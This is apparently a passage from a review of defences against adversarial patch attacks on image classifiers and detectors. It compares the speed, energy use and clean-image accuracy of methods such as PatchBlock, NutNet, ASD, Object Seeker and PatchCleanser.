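PatchBlock took three to four times as long as ResNet-50 and exceeded 33 ms on every device. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process two to four images at a time so that neither processor sits idle. Batching can raise the frame rate but not shorten the delay. At 30 frames a second, the first frame in a group of four waits 100 ms for the last one to arrive before PatchBlock starts.

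PatchBlock is much faster than Jedi and uses much less energy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that PatchBlock takes 0.317 seconds per image and 15.83 joules per batch, while Jedi takes 1.133 seconds and 48.87 joules. They estimated energy from power readings on the laptop, but the 0.317 seconds matches the Orin Nano, so the time and energy figures probably come from different devices.

PatchBlock simplifies roughly the most unusual 1% of windows, apparently including some in every clean image. This does less damage than painting them black. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say accuracy on clean images hardly drops, but the clean results in their tables appear to come from models without PatchBlock.

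NutNet's autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each image, and its developers trained it to reproduce unusual content badly. NutNet applies one threshold to the reconstruction error of each region and another to the change at each pixel, combines the results into a mask, and fills the masked area with grey. It doesn't need a backward pass or a separate model run for each candidate.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe NutNet's overhead as negligible and leave it out of their timing comparison. Zheng and colleagues also rank NutNet among the most efficient defences they tested, although SAC was the fastest. But NutNet saves time partly by masking regions without first checking whether they affect the output, which helps explain why it spoiled clean outputs in the INRIA test.

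Filtering the whole image can be faster still. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) presents ASD, which uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into levels of detail. GPUs can easily run this transform in parallel. On an RTX 3080 GPU, the simplest version slowed Faster R-CNN by 3.6% and raised average precision on attacked images by 23.5 points. Combining four levels added another 9.1 points but made the detector 2.5 times slower.

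### Systematic masking and large models

Some defences avoid the need for a map by covering every part of the image in turn. Object Seeker draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines. Each line divides the image into two parts, and Object Seeker covers one part at a time and runs the detector on the other. The number of additional runs is

2 × (30 + 30) = 120

At 10 ms each, these would take 1,200 ms. But an attacker can't avoid the masks by making the patch look natural, because the masks' positions don't depend on the image.

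Running time depends mainly on the detector. In tests by Wang and colleagues on INRIA photographs, Object Seeker took 4.23 seconds with YOLOv3 and 1.92 seconds with the smaller YOLOv8n. PAD's time fell only from 5.76 to 4.57 seconds, because PAD spends most of its time on its own analysis.

*PatchCleanser* does the same kind of masking for classifiers, in two rounds. It first applies one set of masks and compares the labels. If a masked image gets a different label from the others, *PatchCleanser* applies a second set of masks to that image to decide which label to trust. With 36 masks in each set, the first round would take 360 ms, and each masked image that needs a second round would add another 360 ms. On a clean photograph, a mask over the main object can change the label and trigger a second round.

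Masking small regions one by one is even slower. Han and colleagues estimate that an earlier defence that works this way would take 1,446 seconds to process one 224 by 224 pixel image on hardware like theirs.

Jing and colleagues give no running time for SATED, which uses three large models in succession: a multimodal language model, a segmentation model and an image generator. *Beyond Crash* reports about 200 ms per frame for DiffPure, which cleans an image with a generative model. If SATED's image generator takes a similar time, that step alone would take about six times the 33 ms between frames of a camera running at 30 frames per second. The language model would need more time to examine the scene and explain its decision.
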